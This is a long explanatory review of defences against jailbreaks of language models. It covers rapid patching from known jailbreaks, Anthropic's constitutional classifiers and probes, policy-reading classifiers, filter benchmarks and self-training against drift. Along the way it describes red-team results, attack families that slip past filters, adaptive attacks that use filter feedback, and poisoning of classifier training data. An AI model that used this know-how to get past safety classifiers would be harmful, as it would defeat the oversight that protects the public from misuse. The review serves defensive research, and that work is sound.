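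With more variants, attack success rates roughly halved against the text patterns and the embedding classifier, but hardly improved against the added defensive text. With no variants, the defensive text had done better than both the fine-tuned guard and the text patterns, so a developer with one example and no time to generate more might reasonably start with the defensive text.

Using a more capable generator helped less. Peng and colleagues tried models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. The attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard was about 40% lower with the strongest generator than with the weakest, but it did not fall steadily in between, and the other defences barely benefited. Safety training can make a generator less likely to write jailbreaks, and even a capable model may write variants that are too similar, so capability may not be the limiting factor.

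Language models wrote some of the attacks in the benchmark, which may also have influenced the results. Variants from a similar model might resemble those attacks more than they would a human attacker's prompts.

Anthropic, where some of the researchers worked, later tried the method on attacks written by people. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the test, along with the protections the company introduced with Claude Opus 4, mainly against help with biological weapons. The company took about 16,000 prompts from the red-teaming of its earlier classifiers and split them by date. It generated variants of the jailbreaks in the earlier half, trained on them and tested on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

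This is better evidence than the benchmark, because people wrote the attacks and the test prompts came after the training prompts. But the later red-teamers were attacking the old system, so they had no chance to notice that their methods had stopped working and try something else.

The update also raised the share of advanced biology questions that the classifier wrongly blocked, from 17.9% to 21.5% on one test set. Anthropic thought that generating more harmless examples of advanced biology would probably correct this. A test on ordinary chat would miss this kind of increase, and a developer that patches often cannot accept many such increases.

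### Someone has to notice the jailbreak

Proliferation starts with a jailbreak that the developer already knows about. The benchmark guaranteed this, because the judge model's verdict defined what counted as a success. Peng and colleagues assume that a real developer can also recognise a harmful answer, but only after sending it.

That is plausible for many jailbreaks. A check that runs afterwards can use a large model or a person without keeping the user waiting. Anthropic runs monitors of this kind alongside its real-time classifiers and says they can perform better. But the monitors may miss some of the same jailbreaks as the classifiers. If neither can interpret a disguised answer, the developer gets no example to work from.

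Companies therefore look outside their own traffic too. Anthropic pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a report of a universal jailbreak. It also hires firms to watch public forums and black markets. OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks with web browsing and other tools, lists similar sources: social media, a bounty programme, and signs of jailbreaks in biology-related traffic. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) asked researchers to find one prompt that would get answers to ten biology and chemistry questions.

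Most of these channels find jailbreaks that somebody has published, sold or reported, so they can miss templates that a private group keeps to itself, as one Discord group in Shen and colleagues' study did. Peng and colleagues expect monitoring to work best when most people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use much the same strategies as malicious users. Self-training, in which a classifier learns from its own labels, does not depend on reports in the same way, but it has trouble with jailbreaks that the classifier labels harmless.

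Collecting jailbreaks from strangers is risky because an attacker can submit examples meant to damage the classifier. Redwood Research warned in 2024 that an automated system would have to withstand such attacks. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that attackers can corrupt the training data through the proliferation process itself, so that the classifier blocks harmless prompts or misses jailbreaks. A person who approves each update could catch some of these attempts, but checking thousands of variants would bring back some of the work that proliferation was meant to avoid.

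### How much harm can happen before the patch

Even a developer that notices every jailbreak will notice some late. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer can cause serious damage. It works better when each answer does little harm and an attacker needs many of them. It also works better if people tend to try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as getting a model to swear, before anyone uses it for something dangerous.

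Both OpenAI and Anthropic assume that someone building a biological weapon would need a model's help over weeks or months. Anthropic estimates that this would take dozens of queries. The company says it is not confident about this, and its main analysis leaves out threats that need only brief help.

Redwood Research's post has a simple calculation that shows why the number of queries matters. Suppose an attacker has found a way past the model's refusals, but monitoring still has a 5% chance of catching each harmful query. The chance of catching the attacker at least once in n queries is

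1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ.

For 100 queries this is 99.4%, so the developer could ban the user and patch the jailbreak before the attacker finished. For 10 queries it is only 40%.

The formula treats each query as an independent chance to detect the attacker. This overestimates the chance of detecting a universal jailbreak, because a template that gets past the monitor once will probably get past it again with another payload. In the worst case, the monitor misses all 100 queries for the same reason, and the real chance of detection is close to zero.

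Redwood Research put the number much higher for cybercrime. It reasoned that because skilled hackers are already for hire, a model would do damage mainly by making their labour cheaper. Keeping losses below $100 million might then mean keeping the total number of harmful queries below a limit of more than 100,000, which leaves plenty of time to patch. That estimate dates from early 2024. Models can now work through long security tasks on their own, so one jailbroken session may do as much as a person once did with a great many queries.

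Counting the answers a jailbreak elicits may also overstate how much it helps an attacker. Anthropic ran a trial in which 24 people with a science background but no biology experience spent two or three days planning how to obtain a virus. One group could use only the internet, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a model with safeguards and a jailbreak that an expert had developed. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet-only group, while the group using the model without safeguards did significantly better.

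Each group had only eight people, and Anthropic warned that other jailbreaks might not weaken a model as much. Zhu and colleagues later found that jailbreaks weakened Claude Opus 4.6 only slightly, which supports the warning. If capable models keep most of their ability when jailbroken, each day before a patch matters more than it did in 2025.

### How fast developers say they can patch

Training a new classifier is relatively quick. Most of the delay comes from finding the problem, deciding what kind of fix it needs and deploying the new version. Developers published the following times in 2025.

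| Developer | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Create a new classifier by proliferation | 30–40 minutes |
| Anthropic | Evaluate it | 1–2 hours |
| Anthropic | Put it into service | Sometimes days |
| Anthropic | Resolve a weakness by adjusting the classifiers | Often 1–10 days |
| Anthropic | Develop a new kind of defence for a fundamental weakness | Weeks to months |
| OpenAI | Fix two software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent | Within one business day |

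Anthropic's companion report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), gives a looser target of days to weeks, depending on how serious the jailbreak is. The classifier Anthropic trained after the Fable 5 report in June 2026 took weeks.

The one-day fix comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had found a way to take over the computer the agent was using. The flaws were partly in conventional software, so the fix is a poor guide to how long it takes to update a classifier. In the ChatGPT Agent system card, OpenAI describes how its staff reproduce a jailbreak, confirm that the safeguards missed it, patch the automated systems and decide whether the model needs retraining, but it sets no deadline for these steps.

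For one test of the model that monitors biology conversations, OpenAI gathered jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, along with borderline cases, and had biology experts label every example by hand. The monitor caught 84% of the harmful examples, but about a third of what it flagged was harmless. Proliferation reduces the number of training labels a developer needs, but experts may still need to label the examples used to test whether a patch worked.

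Based on its patching times, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. For that forecast to hold, if each jailbreak stays available for ten days between publication and patch, a new one can appear no more than once every 50 to 100 days. If the company finds and patches each one within a day, a new one can appear every 5 to 10 days.

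The forecast therefore depends as much on how hard jailbreaks are to find as on how fast Anthropic patches them. Anthropic was optimistic partly because of the results of a public challenge against earlier classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four completed all eight, and they took an average of about 50 hours. The forecast also excludes jailbreaks that stay private, which Anthropic considered a less likely threat because a lone attacker would have to find one well before everyone else did.

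### Does patching ever end?

Critics of this approach doubt that a developer can ever catch up. In a position paper listed by Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, researchers compare the safety training of language models to the cat-and-mouse games of computer security. They argue that developers block one attack mechanism but leave many similar ones open. They want developers to work out principled defences in advance, so that attackers can't just get around each new fix.

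Their argument is about training the main model, but it applies to classifiers too. Attackers can also combine techniques, as Wei and colleagues did, and a developer who waits to see each combination before blocking it will always be behind.

Peng and colleagues argue that a developer can limit misuse by patching faster than harm builds up. They don't claim that the patching ever ends, but they say nobody has built a defence that makes it unnecessary, since supposedly strong defences kept failing within hours. They also aim to block whole families of jailbreaks. If one example protects against most moderate changes to a strategy, attackers have to come up with a new strategy each time, which takes longer than rewording an old one.

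Anthropic also expects its classifiers to become more robust with each patch, because in earlier experiments training on some categories of jailbreak helped against categories left out of the training. If that holds generally, a developer does not need a separate patch for every combination of techniques. In the same report, though, Anthropic predicts that some future attacks will get around these measures entirely and require a different kind of defence.

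OpenAI's work with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, somewhat supports this view. From May to August 2025, the institute repeatedly attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI strengthened them between rounds. The two met about once a week, and the institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports. VentureBeat reported that testing of ChatGPT Agent found seven universal exploits and that OpenAI deployed fixes before launch.

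By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account. The testers also had help that real attackers lack, including access to the monitoring model's reasoning. Patching had made universal jailbreaks slower and riskier to develop, but had not eliminated them.

Safeguards did less well in cybersecurity. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. Misuse may be harder to block in cybersecurity because many harmless requests look like attacks. When a skilled tester can find the next jailbreak in hours and a patch takes days, the system is open most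 of the time unless each patch also blocks the attacks that would have come next.

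## 2025: Using written rules to generate training data or make the decision

A developer can have language models generate training data from a written description of what an AI model must not help with. Unlike rapid response, this does not require somebody to notice a jailbreak first. Sharma and colleagues used this method for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which they published in January 2025. Nobody has to label the generated examples by hand, because each example gets its label from the rule used to generate it.

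### From a list of rules to a classifier

The constitution lists forbidden and allowed categories in ordinary language. The constitution for chemical weapons, for example, forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals and allows explanations of high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues consider the allowed categories essential because a classifier trained without them blocks too many harmless questions on the same subject.

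They turned the list into a pair of classifiers in six steps.

1. A *helpful-only* model, whose training never taught it to refuse, writes requests that cover all the categories.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to the requests, and another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Further programs and models rewrite this material in many styles. They translate it, paraphrase it, change the surrounding instructions, apply known jailbreak techniques and combine these changes.
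4. A model reads descriptions of known techniques and writes new attacks, including long ones and ones that unfold over several turns.
5. The developer adds a large pool of harmless text. Anthropic got its pool from contractors and did not use customers' conversations.
6. One language model learns from all this to judge prompts, and another learns to judge answers.

The constitution determines which subjects the training data covers. The disguises come from steps 3 and 4, which use a separate set of techniques the developer already knows.

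The output classifier has to stop a harmful answer partway through, but its training labels apply to whole answers. So after every token it predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful. Training minimises

λ · L + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ),

where y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, pₜ is the prediction after t tokens, and BCE is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from y. L measures how well the model still predicts ordinary text, and λ sets how much that counts. As training goes on, pₜ gradually changes from the score at token t to the highest score so far. This matches real use, where one high score ends the answer and later low scores can't bring it back.

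Bigger classifiers, more generated data and more kinds of rewriting all helped catch more jailbreaks at the same false positive rate. A developer can therefore improve such a classifier by spending more on computing, without paying for more labels.

### What people could get past it

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet using rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. An estimated 183 actively took part and spent about 4,700 hours on it, though the estimate could be off by a third or more in either direction.

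The model did not answer all ten questions in any of their 113 reports, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unguarded model would give. In nine reports, it answered more than six. When the answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, it answered no more than five in any report. One report had looked like a complete success only because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

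The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which no company could sell, and a filter that strict is very hard to get past. The grading also makes the result harder to interpret. The best reports mostly worked by rewording questions until they sounded innocent, or by producing very long answers that earned marks for loosely related detail. The testers' partial successes were therefore probably less useful to a real attacker than the scores suggest. But testers earned money as soon as they reached half the detail, so they had little reason to look for anything better.

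In a replay of a sample of the recorded attacks, 16% succeeded against a helpful-only model and 14% against one with ordinary safety training. Adding the input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and then adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low, probably because the testers had softened their questions so much that even an unguarded model gave little harmful information.

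### New rules for chemical weapons

Sharma and colleagues then wrote a constitution that covered only chemical weapons, used it to generate new data, and trained new classifiers on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They didn't need a hand-labelled dataset for the new rules, though contractors still supplied harmless text.

This time, an automated test replaced the human attackers, using ten chemical-weapons questions and 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques and rewritings that were not in the training data. The attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later summary of the work. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, and by more on questions about chemistry. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

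These figures are much better than the prototype's, but no person tried to break this version. The figures may also be slightly too favorable, because Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attempts in their jailbreak dataset while keeping false positives under fixed limits.

The experiment is good evidence that a new constitution can produce a working classifier. It is weaker evidence of how well the method handles an unfamiliar danger, because the first constitution already covered chemical weapons. Besides changing the rules, the team expanded the allowed categories, reset the thresholds and added more kinds of rewriting. With the same improvements and the original, broader rules, the false positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%. So most of the drop from 44% came from better methods, and the narrower subject probably accounts for much of the rest. When Anthropic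 rewrote its biology rules in August 2026, it was changing a system the public was already using.

### Judging the answer together with its prompt

The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, came out in January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues didn't need a separate training method for its exchange classifier, because an ordinary input classifier also worked when given the answer along with the prompt. Four of the 13 serious jailbreaks against the old pair of classifiers got the model to answer every test question in at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and testers took an average of 27 hours to find each of these four. Only one jailbreak did this against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

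The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run, so the team put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller one checks everything and passes roughly the most suspicious tenth to the larger one. It can be oversensitive because a false alarm only triggers a second check, which the user doesn't notice. The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone, although a more efficient second-stage classifier accounted for a factor of three by itself.

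The small classifier accounted for 77% of the remaining computation because it had to read all the traffic. Using a probe instead removes nearly all of that computation. On Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or some 20,000 times as many.

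The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the activations at each token and turns it into a probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to how it learns. They average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't block an answer. They also give each position t a weight in the training loss proportional to

exp(z̄ₜ / τ),

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. To see why, imagine two answers that begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph. With the weights, positions where the probe sees no harm barely count, while a confident false alarm counts heavily. The probe can therefore treat the opening as harmless and wait.

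The probe's training labels came from an existing constitutional classifier, and labels taken directly from the generated data worked about as well. The probe let through about 1.4% of some 7,000 recorded attacks, from testers whose work had never entered the training data. That almost matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, though the probe flagged more harmless science questions. The two also made different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. The final system uses the probe on all traffic and, for suspicious exchanges, computes

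0.55 · (probe score) + 0.45 · (classifier score).

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems.

| System | Computing cost, old pair = 100 | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output pair | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
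| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Computational overhead improved the most, with the final system adding about 1% to the computation of running Claude Opus 4. The improvement in refusals depends on the comparison. Anthropic's summary reports an 87% drop by comparing 0.05% with the 0.38 points from the chemical-weapons test. Compared with the old pair in the table, the drop is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

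The red-teaming results for the final system are also less conclusive than they look. Testers made 198,000 attempts over about 1,736 hours and found one serious jailbreak, which came after 30 hours and did not get answers to all eight questions. At the two-classifier system's rate, the same number of attempts would produce 1.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about half the time, so the final system may be no more robust than the two-classifier system. There is better evidence that it is more robust than the old pair of classifiers, because at their rate one or no serious jailbreaks would be found about one time in eight.

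Results also depend on who does the testing. Paid testers found no jailbreak that got the two-classifier system to answer every question in full detail, but outside experts then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. Similarly, Anthropic says participants in a bug bounty against the first generation found one universal jailbreak, whereas Sharma and colleagues report none, probably because Anthropic is counting a later public challenge.

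### Classifiers that read the rules each time

When Anthropic changes the constitution, it still has to generate new data and retrain its classifiers. A classifier that reads the rules each time it makes a decision avoids this. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) presented two such models, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, which anyone can download. The user supplies a policy and a piece of text, and the model reasons about how the policy applies to the text before giving a verdict. A video game forum could use either model to find posts about cheating without first collecting examples.

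The models are an open version of Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool. OpenAI trained that tool by rewarding it for reaching the same verdicts as human experts. The model learns from these human labels how to apply policies in general, so OpenAI can reuse that skill when a policy changes.

**Update effort.** Changing the policy takes less time than retraining a classifier, and the developer can try a new wording at once. Someone still has to write the policy well, and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the safety-tools organisation ROOST, advises on how to phrase it and how long to make it. The developer also needs some labelled examples to check whether the new wording works.

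Reasoning about every message is slow and takes a lot of computation. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out conversations about subjects such as biology, and sends only those to Safety Reasoner. Sometimes the check runs while the user is already reading the answer. Safety reasoning has still used as much as 16% of all computation in some launches. Anthropic's system adds about 1%, but it covers fewer kinds of harm, so the two figures are only loosely comparable.

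**Accuracy.** OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested whether models could judge a text correctly under several policies at once, counting a single mistake as failure. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 46.3% of the texts completely right, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. Under this strict scoring, a model that is right about each of 15 policies 95% of the time would get all 15 right for only 46% of texts, if its mistakes were independent. On public datasets that apply one set of rules, the open models did about as well as GPT-5.

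OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate. Sharma and colleagues found something similar when they compared their two trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet acting as a classifier on instructions alone, with step-by-step reasoning, or with 32 examples in the prompt. The trained classifiers caught more jailbreaks than any of these, added fewer refusals and cost less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model with no special training in applying policies, so the gap may be smaller now.

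A model that follows written instructions may also follow instructions hidden in the text it is judging. OpenAI tested how well its models resisted user messages that tried to override a higher-priority instruction. The 120-billion-parameter safeguard model resisted 73% of one kind of attempt, compared with 78% for the ordinary gpt-oss model of that size. The smaller safeguard model resisted 51%, compared with 64% for its ordinary counterpart. OpenAI ran these tests in ordinary chat, a use it does not recommend for the safeguard models, so the risk during classification could be higher or lower.

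### Do they follow a changed rule?

These classifiers are useful to the extent that they follow the policy they are given instead of what they learned in training to treat as harmful. *SingGuard* (2026) tested this with policies that reversed the usual verdict. When the policy allowed something that models normally treat as harmful, Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, was right 74% of the time. When the policy prohibited something normally treated as harmless, it was right only 38% of the time. The best version of SingGuard, a model built to adapt to new policies, was right 57% of the time in the second case. These models were therefore less reliable at enforcing new prohibitions, which matter most to developers because they are needed when new dangers appear.

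Other results look better but come from an easier test. The 8-billion-parameter model in *AdaGuard* (2026) still judged 88.4% of texts correctly when the policy had 51 to 100 rules, and for 77.2% it named exactly the rules that the text broke. But the tests with short and long policies used different texts, so they do not show what happens when a developer changes one rule and keeps everything else the same.

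Not all the benchmarks concern safety, either. DynaBench, a common one, has an average of 13.8 rules per example and a maximum of 91, according to *LPG* (2026), which proposes a faster way to apply policies. *SafePyramid* (2026) argues that some of these rules resemble style instructions, such as a ban on emojis. Checking for an emoji takes far less judgement than deciding whether a chemistry question goes beyond what a student needs, so a high score on the first kind of rule is weak evidence about the second.

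### Models label most items and experts settle the rest

Some categories are hard to define in writing. Google's advertising staff wanted a classifier for clickbait, a category even experts disagree about. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) describe how they combined a language model's labels with a small number of expert labels.

1. A language model reads a short definition and labels a very large set of advertisements.
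2. Software groups the advertisements that the model labelled as clickbait by similarity, and does the same for those it labelled harmless.
3. Where a clickbait group overlaps a harmless one, the software picks out pairs of very similar advertisements with opposite labels.
4. Experts label these pairs. If there are too many, the software favours pairs that represent more of the data.
5. Some of the experts' labels, chosen at random, go into training the model and the rest into testing it, and the cycle repeats until the model stops improving.

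This is a form of active learning, like the loop that Markov and colleagues built for OpenAI's 2022 filter. That loop selected items with scores near 0.5. Google's method selects similar items that the model labels differently, so it can find mistakes the model made with high confidence.

Krause and Chang measured success with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is how often two labellers agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. When 95% of items are harmless, two people who label at random in that proportion agree 90.5% of the time, so actual agreement of 95% gives a kappa of only 0.47.

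They compared training on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers with training on 250 to 450 labels from experts, using two tasks of different difficulty.

| | Easier task, crowd labels | Easier task, expert labels | Harder task, crowd labels | Harder task, expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 1.8 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Model with 3.25 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
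| Experts compared with each other | – | 0.81 | – | 0.78 |

A few hundred expert labels did at least as well as 100,000 cheaper ones. The larger model improved much more than the smaller one, which gained almost nothing. Neither came close to matching the experts. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models that Google uses in production, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results.

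It is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the right advertisements, because the expert labels were also better. The crowd workers' agreement with the experts was only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. Having experts label a few hundred random advertisements would have separated the two effects. Krause and Chang say the method reliably beats crowd labels only when the experts' agreement with each other is above about 0.8, so a company can't replace the experts with whoever is available.

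The study did not test jailbreaks, although advertisers may try to slip past a filter. The method would work best on borderline requests, such as security questions that could come from either a defender or an attacker. It would help less with a well-disguised jailbreak. If the first model labels every example of a new technique as harmless, no similar item has the opposite label, so no pair reaches an expert.

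### A new rule does not reveal a new disguise

The same gap affects both ways of using written rules. If a developer decides to forbid help with a substance that the constitution used to allow, it adds a line, and the pipeline produces requests about the substance in every language and disguise on its list. A policy-reading classifier needs only the new line. But if the substance was already forbidden and attackers find a new way to hide questions about it, rewriting the rule doesn't help the classifier recognise those questions.

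The constitution behind Anthropic's original pair of classifiers already forbade the content that testers extracted by splitting the evidence between prompt and answer. Cunningham and colleagues fixed this weakness by changing the design so that the classifier sees the whole exchange. A developer can address a simpler disguise by adding the technique to the rewriting step and generating new data, or by using proliferation, but only after someone has discovered it.

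The separation is not complete. The low success rate of the held-out attacks in the chemical-weapons test suggests that training on many disguises gives some protection against others. A developer can also forbid disguise itself. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block prompts that try to set up a code between the user and the model, whatever the subject. Such a rule works against new techniques, but it may also block people who enjoy puzzles and ciphers. And a classifier that reasons may work out what a disguised request means even if it wasn't trained on that disguise.

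### How well filters catch different techniques

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six filters against ten published attack methods from five families in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, which first appeared in December 2025. They ran the attacks against seven models and checked the filters on the prompts and, where possible, the answers. They used 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. The filters included OpenAI's moderation service, Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had no special training as a filter.

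The table shows the share of attempts against GPT-4 Turbo that each of these three missed, with one method for each family. The last row shows how often each of the three flagged the harmless requests.

| | OpenAI moderation | Llama Guard | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that another model writes and refines | 38% | 21% | 1% |
| Automatically optimised prompts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Requests in disguised or scattered form | 43% | 19% | 2% |
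| Requests inside coding tasks | 47% | 21% | 1% |
| Gradual approaches over several turns | 22% | 4% | 1% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 5% | 6% | 14% |

The optimised prompts were among the most effective against unprotected models, succeeding 97% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo. They were also the easiest to filter, because their harmful purpose is obvious. Attacks that resemble ordinary writing or programming got past the two conventional filters much more often. Reasoning seems to have helped with every family except the optimised prompts, which all three filters caught. This supports the idea that a capable classifier can recognise some disguised attacks without training on those disguises.

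With reasoning, o3 took about 7 seconds and cost about one cent per conversation, while Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds. Running o3 on a million conversations a day would cost nearly $10,000, so it makes more sense as the second stage of a cascade. But it would then check only the conversations that the first stage passes on, and the cheap filters missed the most in the families where o3 had the greatest advantage. o3 also flagged 14% of the harmless requests. These requests, such as one for a history of bomb technology, were deliberately difficult, and the rate on ordinary traffic would be lower.

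Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack they tried can be detected by at least one of the six filters. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a developer can't know in advance which filter will catch the next technique, and running all six would combine their false positives. Meta's PromptGuard flagged almost every attack but also every harmless request in the test of false positives. GradSafe caught 97% of the multi-turn attacks on GPT-4 Turbo but none of those inside coding tasks.

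An attempt that a filter misses is not necessarily a successful jailbreak. Even without a filter, the disguised requests in the table obtained forbidden help from GPT-4 Turbo only 12% of the time. The filters rank similarly when only successful attacks are counted. Disguised requests succeeded in 67% of attempts against the small open model Mistral 7B. Given only the prompt, OpenAI's moderation service missed more than half of these successes, Llama Guard missed about a fifth and o3 missed none. Some of the published figures contradict each other, so only the large differences deserve much weight. For example, one filter reportedly flagged 76% of a set of prompts yet let 39% of the attempts through.

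In all these tests the attackers ignored the filter, but Xin and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the attacker adapted to it. They used an attack in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until it works on another model, here Mistral 7B. With OpenAI's moderation service in place, the attack succeeded 28.4% of the time. When the attacking model was also told whether each attempt had passed the filter, the attack succeeded 88.3% of the time, close to the 97.6% without a filter.

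Xin and colleagues point out that the filter still made the attack take more effort. The average number of rounds rose from 2.0 to 3.4, which is little extra work for an automated attacker. This was one attack against one of the weaker filters, and better ones may hold out much longer, as the 30 hours that testers needed against Anthropic's final system suggest. Those testers had to work from a live system's refusals, and a company can ban an account that gets too many refusals. An attacker who can run the filter on their own hardware, as anyone can with Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard, can practise for as long as they like without being noticed.

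## 2025: Measuring ten months of drift and retraining without new labels

Proliferation and written rules give a developer labelled examples without hand labelling, but a language model writes most of those examples. A deployed service also receives a huge number of real, unlabelled prompts every day. In April 2025 Piet and colleagues tested whether a classifier could label these prompts itself and learn from those labels, a method known as *self-training*.

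### Ten months of traffic, partly simulated

Companies keep their users' traffic private, so Piet and colleagues built a substitute dataset of about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from real conversations in WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks are ones people posted on forums and websites, which the researchers selected from Shen and colleagues' collection. They simulated the other 3,000.

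The simulation uses 188 archived snapshots of JailbreakChat, a site where users voted on templates. The researchers used these to work out how the votes for 76 templates changed over time, and they assumed two kinds of user. Novices favor popular templates, choosing template i with probability proportional to its net votes vᵢ. Experienced users favor trending templates, so their probability of choosing one is proportional to dvᵢ/dt, the rate at which its votes are rising. The researchers drew ten templates for each day, and each draw was equally likely to be made by a novice or an experienced user. A template could not be drawn before the day it gained the most votes.

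Nearly every jailbreak then got its own harmful request as a payload, so that a classifier could not do well by memorising the requests. The resulting dataset is a plausible guess at what people sent, but votes on a website show which templates visitors liked, and those may differ from the ones they used.

The collection includes only human-written jailbreaks that fit in one message and work with many payloads. It leaves out jailbreaks that approach a request over several turns and those found by programs that search for text that breaks a model. Piet and colleagues thought both were less common because they require more resources from the attacker.

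### A classifier trained once

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the first month of data, using human labels, and then ran it unchanged on the other nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Its confidence in identifying jailbreaks fell gradually, which suggested to them that a classifier might keep up by retraining on its own labels.

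The rise is probably real, but it is based on few prompts. If the jailbreaks are spread evenly across the months, the last month has about 390, and a 5.5% miss rate is about 21 misses. The simulation can easily draw one popular template that many times in a month, so a handful of templates may account for most of the measured drift.

### How self-training works

The procedure has four steps.

1. People label all the prompts from the first month, and the developer trains the classifier on them.
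2. Over the next week, the classifier labels every new prompt as a jailbreak or harmless.
3. The developer adds the week's prompts to the training data and treats the classifier's labels as correct.
4. The developer retrains the classifier on all the data collected so far, and the new version labels the following week.

In symbols, if fₜ is the classifier in week t and Dₜ its training data, then

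Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ ∪ {(x, fₜ(x)) : x arrived in week t}

and training on Dₜ₊₁ produces fₜ₊₁.

A classifier can learn to detect new jailbreak phrases by retraining on its own labels. Suppose somebody rewrites a role-play template, keeping some familiar phrases and adding new ones. The classifier labels the prompt a jailbreak because of the familiar phrases, perhaps with a score just above the threshold. Retraining on that label teaches it to associate the new phrases with jailbreaks too, so it can catch a later version that contains none of the familiar ones. This works only if each version has enough in common with the one before.

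Piet and colleagues compared self-training with not retraining at all and with retraining after people labeled every prompt every week. No company could afford that much labeling, but it shows the best result that retraining could achieve.

| Share of jailbreaks caught | At a 1% false positive rate | At a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
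| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter setting, the frozen classifier misses 42 of every 1,000 jailbreaks and the self-trained one misses three. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times with different random seeds, and the margin of error for both retrained versions was under 0.1 percentage points. For the frozen classifier it was about two points, so the size of the improvement is less certain than the final accuracy.

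The gap was wider in the last month, when the frozen classifier caught 94.5% at a 0.1% false positive rate. The self-trained classifier still caught 99.7%, even when it retrained only once a month.

PromptGuard, Meta's ready-made detector, caught 86.9% at a 1% false positive rate. It had not been trained on this collection, and it can process only 512 tokens at a time, so the researchers had to split long prompts into pieces.

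### Where self-training failed

Self-training needed enough human labels to start from. When Piet and colleagues gave the classifier human labels for only the first week, it could not reach a 0.1% false positive rate. They therefore compared the results at 0.3%, where the frozen classifier caught 95.5%.

| Time between retrainings, after one week of human labels | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
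| A week | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| A month | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| Two months | 95.5% | 99.6% |

With two months between retrainings, self-training was no better than not retraining the classifier at all. After a full month of human labels, monthly retraining had been as good as weekly retraining, so long intervals seem to hurt mainly when the classifier is already unreliable. More of its mistakes then build up between retrainings, and it is trained on all of them.

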